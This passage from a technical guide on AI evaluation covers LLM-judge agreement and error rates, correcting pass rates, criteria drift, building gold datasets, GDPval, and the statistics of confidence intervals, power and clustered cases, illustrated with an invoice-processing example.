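Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, based on how often each side gives a "pass". The judge that passes everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

A single kappa can obscure large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 against the human raters' consensus, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A team that relied on the overall figure would trust the judge too much on some criteria and too little on others.

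It also matters whether an AI judge errs by being too lenient or too strict. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four frontier models with clinicians on judging whether an AI system had responded appropriately when it lacked information. Measured against the stricter clinician, all four models erred far more often by being lenient than by being strict, and GPT-5.5 passed 17 responses that this clinician had failed. Requiring all four to agree didn't solve the problem. It gave a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.55 for Grok, the best single judge, and both estimates are very uncertain.

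A judge of legal answers erred in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), 61.2% of answers passed both the judge and the human raters, 27.1% failed both, 10.8% failed only the judge and 0.9% failed only the humans. The judge's false-reject rate was therefore 15% and its false-accept rate about 3%. It tended to fail answers that were accurate but underspecified. Although the judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers, it would score the system at 62%, compared with the humans' 72%.

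Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models agreed more closely with the original expert panels' scores for diagnoses (rank correlation 0.68) than a second human panel did (0.40). The second panel scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury.

None of these figures measure how many real defects a judge stops once it is in a working product. Zhang and colleagues measured this for their ordering agent by having people review the full conversations. In one batch, the automatic gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

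The LLM judge did detect these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart. But the judge could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 were recorded under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. This is one company's account of one product, and the fault was mostly in how engineers had connected the parts. Running a few conversations with planted faults through the whole system would have revealed this, whereas measuring the judge's agreement with experts would not have.

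### Correcting a pass rate for the check's errors

A check's pass rate is not the share of outputs that are good, but if the team knows the check's error rates, it can estimate one from the other. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that pass, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that fail. (*AI Evals* counts an error as the "positive" result, which reverses the two names.) In these terms, the observed pass rate (the denominator of the formula for P(good | pass)) is:

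observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 80% of a month's records pass the company's validator, which has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The formula gives 0.40 / 0.58, so about 69% of the records are good. Out of 1,000 records, 690 are good and 676 of those pass, while 310 are bad and 124 of those pass, for a total of 800 passes. Swapping sensitivity and specificity in the formula gives 134%, which is impossible.

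*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pass rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. For this validator the threshold is about 95%, so the pass rate will be too high unless the system's true rate is at least that.

The error rates are also estimates. If they come from the clerks' 400 invoices, the specificity of 0.60 is estimated from the 40 records that the system got wrong. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that allows for this, and here the interval runs from about 58% to 77%. About three quarters of the variance comes from having only 40 bad records, so labelling more good ones would barely help. If a clerk instead checked 400 of the new records directly, the margin of error would be about half as wide. Lee and colleagues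 also compared seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers, and found that human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better. The correction is most useful when the labels already exist and the check is accurate.

The size of the correction for a judge's errors also depends on the rate being measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate was around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than a percentage point. A raw rate of 5%, about the rate for some pairs involving humans, would drop to about 2%.

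The formula is unreliable when its denominator is small. When sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, the check passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality. Too few labels can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

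A less obvious danger is measuring a check's error rates on one system and applying them to another. The new model from earlier, for example, always adds correctly but still enters wrong suppliers and dates. The check catches none of these errors, so its specificity has fallen from 0.60 to zero. The model's records are 96% good, and 98.1% of them pass. With the old specificity, the formula estimates that 100.1% of the records are good.

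Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for answers from one model and 1.38 for answers from another. Applying one model's error rates to both could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends labelling some outputs from each model and checking that the judge's error rates are similar before using the same rates for both. A company that replaces the model producing its content therefore has to validate the judge again.

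### EvalGen and criteria drift

All of these measurements use the human labels as the ground truth. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write checks that agree with their own judgement, and found that this judgement changed.

EvalGen starts from the instructions that a developer has written for a language model. GPT-4 reads them and suggests criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as Python code or as instructions for an LLM judge. While these run, the developer gives a thumbs up or down to a sample of outputs. EvalGen picks the candidate for each criterion that best matches the grades, and reports two figures for the whole set:

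- *coverage*, the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails
- *false failure rate*, the share of good outputs that at least one check fails

Coverage is one minus the false-accept rate, and the false failure rate is the false-reject rate. EvalGen's alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes checks and picks the smallest adequate set without asking anyone about the criteria. They labelled all the outputs of two tasks: extracting facts from 84 medical conversations without revealing personal details, and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. SPADE received all the labels, while EvalGen received only 16 per task.

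| Task | Tool | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Products | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Products | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |

For the product descriptions, SPADE generated a function that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used an LLM judge to decide whether the text was entirely positive. The comparison favours EvalGen somewhat, since the people who chose its criteria had also labelled the outputs. Neither tool did well in absolute terms. About 68% of all the medical outputs were good, compared with about 74% of those that passed the checks. The models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current judges can do.

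The user study is less dated. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to check a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They liked the suggested criteria, but when asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, they gave scores from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4.

One reason was that participants kept changing their minds. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two people first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most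 items were proper nouns. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

Participants could also mean different things by the same words. They all wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. Both got a check that searched for the hash sign, which suited only the second participant. No amount of grading would have fixed this for the first, because all the candidate checks were based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

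Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't settle people's criteria, because the criteria adapt to the outputs people see. A study of nine people in a single session can't establish that, and criteria surely drift less for an invoice total than for a letter disputing a charge. But even the clerks may start by failing records that say "Marlow Paper Ltd" instead of "Marlow Paper" and later decide that the difference doesn't matter. *AI Evals*, which draws on a course Shankar helps teach, recommends reading and annotating at least 30 outputs before writing detailed criteria. If the clerks still change their minds at the sixtieth record, they have to go back over the first 59, or the check's error rates will mix two standards.

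## How is a gold dataset built to represent the real work?

So far the clerks' 400 invoices have served as the truth about the company's AI system. But they included no credit notes, so they couldn't show how the system handles them. To build a set that represents the real work, the company would:

1. name the population of cases that its claim is about
2. draw a random sample of real inputs from that population
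3. add extra cases from groups that are rare but costly to get wrong
4. write the criteria for a right answer
5. have at least two experts label each case independently
6. measure how far the experts agree, and settle their disputes
7. run a reference solution, an answer known to be right, through the grader for each case
8. lock the set and give it a version number

### Drawing the cases

The clerks probably sampled from the wrong population. If credit notes are 2% of the documents that suppliers send, 400 documents drawn at random would include about eight. The chance of drawing none is 0.98^400, or about 1 in 3,200. The clerks more likely drew from a folder of invoices, where nobody files credit notes. Their sample may have represented that folder well, but the company's claim covers every document that its AI system turns into a payment record. The right population is everything that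 arrived over, say, the past year.

Random sampling is rare even in published research. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 7.0% of the articles relied on it exclusively. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and 27.0% used some. Researchers often can't sample at random because they have no list of all the cases they care about, but a company with a year of supplier documents can draw a random sample from them.

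Other ways of choosing cases help find failures but misrepresent the work as a whole. *AI Evals* notes that a sample chosen from users' complaints misses problems nobody reports, and that a classifier trained to flag likely failures favours the kinds it already recognises. An overpaid supplier has less reason to complain than an underpaid one, so a set built from complaints might also have had too few credit notes.

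A new product has no past inputs to sample. Microsoft dealt with this by holding a workshop in which a customer's experts wrote down questions they would ask an AI assistant. For each question, the team wrote a database query that returned the right answer and ran it on a typical case, a case where the correct result was empty and a case with an unusually large or messy result. The experts then checked the answers in a spreadsheet over repeated rounds. Microsoft prefers this to having developers make up questions, because those often miss users' priorities and vocabulary. Still, people in a workshop don't recall their questions in proportion to how often they ask them, so a score of 90% on such a set doesn't mean the assistant will answer 90% of real questions correctly.

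### Weighting the rare cases

Credit notes make up only 2% of traffic, so a random sample of 500 documents would contain about ten, too few to show much about how the system handles them. If the clerks drew their 400 invoices at random from the folder, the company can keep those and add 100 credit notes, also drawn at random. Credit notes would then make up 20% of the set, ten times their share of traffic.

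After the repairs in March, say, the system gets 360 of the 400 invoices and 60 of the 100 credit notes completely right. That is 420 out of 500, or 84%. To estimate how it does on the company's actual mix of documents, each group has to count in proportion to its share of traffic:

weighted score = 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.894

So the estimate is 89.4%. The raw score can even get the direction of a change wrong, as it would if the company tried a new model that was better at credit notes but slightly worse at invoices:

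| | Invoices right | Credit notes right | Raw score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 360 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 84.0% | 89.4% |
| New model | 352 of 400 | 90 of 100 | 88.4% | 88.0% |

The weighted score can hide serious failures on credit notes. If the current model got every credit note wrong, its weighted score would fall only to 88.2%, even though a company that pays a £360 credit note instead of deducting it ends up £720 out of pocket. The company should therefore report the score for credit notes separately and could require a minimum score for them in its release gate.

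Weighting works only if the company knows each group's share of traffic and samples cases at random within each group. If credit notes rise to 5% of traffic, the company can change the weights without labelling anything new. But a case that someone added because the system failed on it, like Marlow's credit note from March, doesn't represent any known share of traffic, so it belongs in the test suite but not in the weighted score.

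### Writing criteria and measuring agreement

Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts working independently would agree on whether an answer passes. The task also has to mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for AI agents, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Similarly, if an invoice says only "payment within 30 days", the criteria must specify whether to count from the invoice's date or its arrival.

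Two clerks' payment records are easy to compare, but their judgements of a letter disputing a charge are not. Suppose both clerks read 100 letters written by the AI system and mark each one as acceptable or not:

| | Second clerk accepts | Second clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First clerk accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **First clerk rejects** | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 82 letters, which sounds reassuring, but Cohen's kappa is much lower. The first clerk accepts 80% and the second 78%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.668, and

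κ = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.46

The two clerks' agreement beyond chance was less than half of the maximum possible. They both rejected only 12 of the 30 letters that at least one of them rejected. A grader built on these labels would depend heavily on which clerk supplied them.

The company should calculate kappa before the clerks discuss their answers, since afterwards it would mostly measure how well they compromise. *AI Evals* suggests settling each dispute by asking which part of the criteria caused it and what rule would make similar cases clear. The team adds that rule and relabels the cases it affects. If the clerks still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason.

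*AI Evals* recommends a single expert for most small and medium-sized companies, on the grounds that one person avoids conflicting labels and long arguments. That makes sense for improving a product quickly, but it weakens assurance because nobody can tell how far the score depends on that person's taste. As a compromise, a second expert could label a random part of the set, which would take little extra work. The two experts could still agree on a wrong label, for example if both recorded a credit note as money to pay.

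### Reference solutions and versions

A reference solution is a known good answer that should pass every grader for its case. For an invoice, it can be the record the clerks agreed on. If they typed the due date as "5 June" and the grader accepts only 2026-06-05, the right answer fails and the team knows it has to fix the case. Without a reference solution, the team may mistake the error for a weakness of the AI system. Anthropic says that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken.

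A reference solution shows that the grader passes one right answer. That is enough for an invoice total, but for a letter the team would want several good examples by different people, and some bad ones to confirm that the grader rejects them.

The team then locks the set, so that nobody can quietly drop awkward cases after seeing the results, and records the version number with every score. The set will still have to change as suppliers and products do. *AI Evals* warns that scores on the old and new versions may not be comparable. The company can measure the difference by running the same system on both. If it gets 89% on version 1 and 86% on version 2, the new version is probably harder, and the drop doesn't show that the system got worse.

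### Testing both directions

After March, the team might add only credit notes. A system that put a minus sign in front of every amount would pass all of those cases but fail on the 400 ordinary invoices. A system that added the minus sign only when the word "credit" appeared might pass both. To catch shortcuts like this, the set also needs invoices that resemble credit notes, such as one that offers "30 days' credit" or mentions an earlier refund.

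In January 2026, Anthropic described how it built tests for web search in its Claude.ai app. The tests included questions where Claude should search, such as one about the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If the tests had covered only the first kind, the team could have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the model's instructions and the tests.

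The same approach can test whether a system withholds an answer when it should. *AI Evals* recommends starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, though it says their variety and difficulty matter more than the exact ratio. The company could include both legible invoices and invoices with a coffee stain over the total, for which the right answer is null.

A balanced gold dataset doesn't match the proportions of real work. If half the test invoices were stained, a system that read every legible total correctly but always guessed at the stained ones would score about 50%. In live use, where stains are rare, it would get nearly every total right. The company needs the balanced set to detect the guessing, and must then weight the results by each invoice type's share of live traffic to estimate how often the guessing matters.

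### Should the criteria come before the failures?

The procedure above sets the criteria before anyone reads the system's output, and many practitioners would object. *AI Evals* answers "Generally no" to the question of whether teams should write evaluators before building a feature. It recommends that reviewers annotate outputs first, then group their notes into types of failure and base the criteria on those, because a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict and a reviewer with a detailed checklist may overlook whatever isn't on it.

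*Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes an AI lesson planner at Nova Escola, a Brazilian non-profit education platform. Lucas Machado Rocha, who was working on the planner, wrote a rubric before analysing the planner's errors. The planner never failed most of his criteria, so the team had spent time on labels it didn't need. The team also built an automated check for lesson plans that had two learning goals instead of one, but changing the planner's instructions fixed that problem.

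The two people labelling Nova Escola's data also agreed less often than chance would predict. This can happen even when labellers agree on most items. If each rejects 10% of the lesson plans but they never reject the same one, they agree on 80%, while chance would give 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. The team rewrote the rubric with teaching experts and labelled the data again.

Labels on criteria that never failed can be worth collecting when the purpose is assurance, although Husain counts them as wasted and they didn't help improve the planner. If one criterion was that a science lesson mustn't include a dangerous experiment, a school would want to know that nobody found a violation.

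Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned ability before the agent has it, then working on the agent until it passes. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about an unusual case, but they have to settle the disagreement to write the test. Tests that today's models mostly fail also let a team see quickly whether a new model has made a planned feature possible.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Anthropic also tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and *AI Evals* makes an exception for constraints where success is clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. The company can write a test first if it can say what is right without seeing any output. Under accounting rules, a credit note reduces what the company owes, so it could have written a test for that before the AI system existed. It couldn't have listed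 every way a letter might annoy a supplier, so for letters it should read the outputs before writing tests.

Reading first also helps with well-known rules that nobody thinks to test. A clerk who compared 100 randomly chosen records with their documents would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one credit note.

### GDPval, a set built by professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a much more expensive version of this procedure to measure how well AI models do professional work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From these they chose 44 occupations that paid the most in total wages and in which at least 60% of the work was digital. They hired fewer than one in ten applicants to write the tasks. Those hired had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average.

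Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task made up of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. At least three people reviewed each task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, as a "gold subset". An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one of these.

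An expert from the occupation reads the request and ranks at least two unlabelled products, one of them by a human professional. The expert has no answer key, because two good slide decks can look completely different. Each comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's product wins or ties. A win shows that a grader preferred the model's product to one professional's work, but it doesn't show that the product was correct.

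To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number H: 1 if the grader preferred the model's product, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

which came to 70.8%. They decided against kappa because they thought it less suited to scores with ordered levels, but a rough conversion helps in reading the figure. If there were no ties and graders chose the model's product half the time, chance alone would give 50%, and 70.8% would amount to a kappa of about 0.42. That is slightly worse than the two clerks with their letters. When other experts looked again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings said that its product was actually the better one.

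OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as within 5% of human agreement, though the gap is 5.1 percentage points. On the same rough conversion, the grader's kappa would be 0.31, about a quarter lower than the human figure. The grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. It was based on GPT-5, and models often favour their own answers.

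Graders may agree more easily when the criteria are more specific. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each of the 1,100 finance and law tasks in Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*. Two experts agreed 79.6% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with GDPval's, because deciding whether an answer meets one criterion is a narrower judgment than deciding which of two products is better.

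GDPval leaves out a good deal of professional work, including physical tasks and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a firm's own software or communication between people. Each request also contains the full context, whereas at work much of the effort goes into finding out what to do. To test the effect of missing context, Patwardhan and colleagues removed details such as where to find data in the files, cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, and found that GPT-5 did worse.

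Coverage also depends on what is counted. The gold subset includes 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. Because the subset contains five tasks from every occupation, a simple average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one. The average would be a poor estimate of the share of economic activity a model could do, even if the tasks within each occupation were chosen at random.

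Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it's a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to be concentrated in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their rival benchmark deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. They have an obvious interest in criticising GDPval, which they say is still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of new models. But much of the dispute is about what the score should mean. *GDPx* might be more useful to a buyer of AI for chip design, but it would be of very little use to an insurer.

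### Synthetic cases

When real cases are scarce, a language model can write some. *AI Evals* recommends choosing a few dimensions along which real inputs vary and combining their values, because simply asking for test inputs tends to produce generic and repetitive ones. For the company, the dimensions might be the type of document (invoice, credit note or reminder), the layout (one page, several pages or a table without lines) and the quality of the scan (clean, crooked or stained). A model can then write a document for each of the 27 combinations, and a person can discard those that make no sense.

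For a task like reading invoices, synthetic cases also have known answers, because the company chooses the supplier, amounts and date that software then prints on the page. It can make 100 credit notes in an afternoon instead of waiting for real ones to arrive.

These cases can't show how common a problem is, because the company decides how many of each kind to make. *AI Evals* also describes them as unreliable for specialised documents, for languages with little training data and for groups of users whom models tend to misrepresent. A synthetic credit note will probably have "CREDIT NOTE" printed across the top, but a real one might be an ordinary invoice with "please deduct" handwritten on it. A system that passes every synthetic case could still mistake the real one for a bill and pay it.

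To find out how much this matters, the company can compare the system's scores on real and synthetic credit notes once it has enough real ones. If the system gets 95% of the synthetic notes right but only 60% of the real ones, the synthetic notes are missing something that makes the real ones hard. The company can make this comparison only for kinds of document that someone thought to include.

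## How many cases are needed, and what can a score support?

A system that gets 45 of 50 cases right has the same score as one that gets 900 of 1,000 right, but the larger set supports a much more precise claim. If the cases are a random sample of the company's documents, the score estimates the system's true pass rate, which is the share of all those documents it would get right. To apply that rate to next month's payments, the company must also assume that future documents will resemble the sampled ones. Confidence intervals, error bounds and sample sizes all depend on this assumption.

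### Error bars on a pass rate

The usual measure of a score's precision is its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n is the number of cases. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A score of 45 correct out of 50 is 90%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 81.7% to 98.3%. For 900 out of 1,000, the score is the same but the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. Twenty times as many cases make the interval only about 4.5 times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

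This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large enough samples roughly follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the calculation for tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it fails on small sets. A score of 50 out of 50 has a standard error of zero, which would mean the system is certain to be perfect, and 49 out of 50 gives an interval that extends to nearly 102%. The intervals are also unreliable for less extreme scores. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of systems with known pass rates, and with 100 cases the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

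They recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every candidate rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error now comes from the candidate rate, not the observed score, so it doesn't vanish when the score is perfect.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
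| 900 of 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, gives almost the same result for 45 of 50. At 1,000 cases the choice of interval hardly matters. On the company's credit notes, the system got 60 out of 100 right. The Wilson interval for that score is 50% to 69%, so it is unclear whether the system meets a release gate that requires a true rate of at least 60%.

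### What no failures can establish

Suppose a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds that none names the wrong supplier. The system might still make this mistake occasionally. If it does so with probability p on each record, independently, the chance of 300 clean records is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p is 1% and 0.2% when p is 2%.

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with n clean cases, set the chance of seeing them to 5%:

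(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. By this rule, 300 clean cases support a claim of "under 1%", while a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean cases, which would take a clerk 1,000 hours to check at two minutes each. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

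*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, somebody has to specify what they believed about the rate before the test.

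The bound is also weaker than it sounds. If the company makes 1,000 payments a month, an error rate under 1% could still mean that nearly ten go to the wrong supplier each month.

### Detecting a small drop

Before replacing a model, a company wants to know whether the new one is worse. Detecting a drop of about 3% takes far more cases than most teams have. Anthropic's tests at first missed a drop of about that size in its coding tool, Claude Code.

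The number depends on two risks. The team might see a drop where none exists, which it usually limits to 5%. It might also miss a real drop. *Power* is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85. If each version runs on its own random sample, the number of cases per version is

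n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 cases per version. Detecting a drop half that size would take roughly four times as many.

Running both versions on the same cases is much more efficient, because difficult cases then count against both. Only the cases where the verdicts differ carry information about which version is better. If d is the share of such cases, Miller's formula for paired comparisons reduces, for pass or fail verdicts and a small difference, to approximately

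n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If d, the share of cases that only one version gets right, is 10%, this gives about 870 cases. The old version alone would be right on about 57 and the new version alone on about 30. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, d would be about 34%, and testing both versions on the same cases would not reduce the number needed.

The company's choice between two models now looks less clear. The weighted score favoured the current model because that model got 360 of the 400 invoices right and the new one got 352. Suppose the models' results differed on 40 invoices, with the current model right on 24 and the new one right on 16. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The gain on credit notes, from 60 to 90 out of 100, is too large to put down to chance. So the company knows that the new model is better at credit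 notes, but not that it is worse at invoices or worse overall.

With 400 invoices and 10% of verdicts differing, the company would detect a true drop of three percentage points slightly less than half the time, so "no significant difference" would be poor evidence that nothing had got worse. A larger set would make such a drop easier to detect.

Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks is still reasonable early in development, when a single change often has a large effect. Detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes only about 20 cases per version under the formula for separate samples, though this figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor at that size. The same set becomes too small once the team has made the large improvements and needs to detect smaller ones.

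### Cases that resemble each other

So far each case has counted as independent evidence. Suppose instead that the clerks had picked 20 suppliers and taken 20 invoices from each. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so a system that misreads one will often misread the rest.

The cost depends on the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. With m cases per group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

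1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 400 invoices are worth about 60 independent ones. The margin of error on a score of 90% grows from 3 percentage points to nearly 8. A simple random sample of the year's invoices avoids this problem if the claim covers only those suppliers, but not if it extends to new ones, because 30 invoices from Marlow Paper provide little information about a firm with a different layout.

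When cases come in groups, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlation between results in the same group. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the variation in scores on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each maths problem from a template. A small model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary confidence interval was about as wide as with 100, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

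Grouping matters less when the cases within a group have less in common. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects, but the project explains about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Qiu still found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when a set has very few groups. If every invoice comes from one supplier, the invoices contain no information about how suppliers differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results. Data from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench predicted the spread of scores for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The company could likewise estimate ρ from old results from many suppliers before deciding how many new invoices the clerks should label.

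### Running the same cases again

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a case that passes today may fail tomorrow. Repeating each case reduces the noise this adds to the score, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having chosen these cases and not others. Miller separates the two. If each of n cases runs K times, the variance of the score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

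where x is a case's own pass rate and σ² is the variance of a single verdict on that case.

In Miller's example, pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Running each case twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Unlimited repetition would cut it by at most two thirds. Doubling the number of cases instead would halve it, but each new case needs a label, unlike a repeat. A team that runs 400 invoices five times still has 400 cases, though with steadier scores. Treating the results as 2,000 independent cases would make the confidence interval too narrow.

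Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) to get steadier results, unless the team wants to know how the model behaves at the new setting. In a simplified true-or-false test with the same spread of pass rates, removing the randomness makes every case a certain pass or a certain fail. The variance between cases triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run doesn't change, but repeating the cases can no longer reduce it.

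Repetition also measures consistency, which matters in its own right. Two common metrics treat repeated attempts in opposite ways:

- *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- *pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed

If a system succeeds on a task 75% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic considers pass@k suitable when one good solution is enough, and pass^k suitable for agents that customers expect to work every time. A programmer who can test three suggested fixes and keep the one that works benefits from a high pass@3. The company benefits only if something can pick out the right payment record from the three, which is the oracle problem again.

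Cubing the average score doesn't generally give the right pass^3 for a whole set of tasks. If half the tasks have a success rate of 90% and the other half 50%, the average is 70%, and 0.7³ is 34%. The real pass^3 is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, which is 43%. If three quarters of the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, the average and pass^3 are both 75%. The team has to repeat each task to find out how success rates vary between tasks.

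### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a company that makes 12,000 payments a year has about a 70% chance of at least one failure that year, since 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 0.70. Where one failure can kill people, engineers have to require much lower rates, and using the rule of three to show that a system meets them would soon take more failure-free tests than is practical to run.

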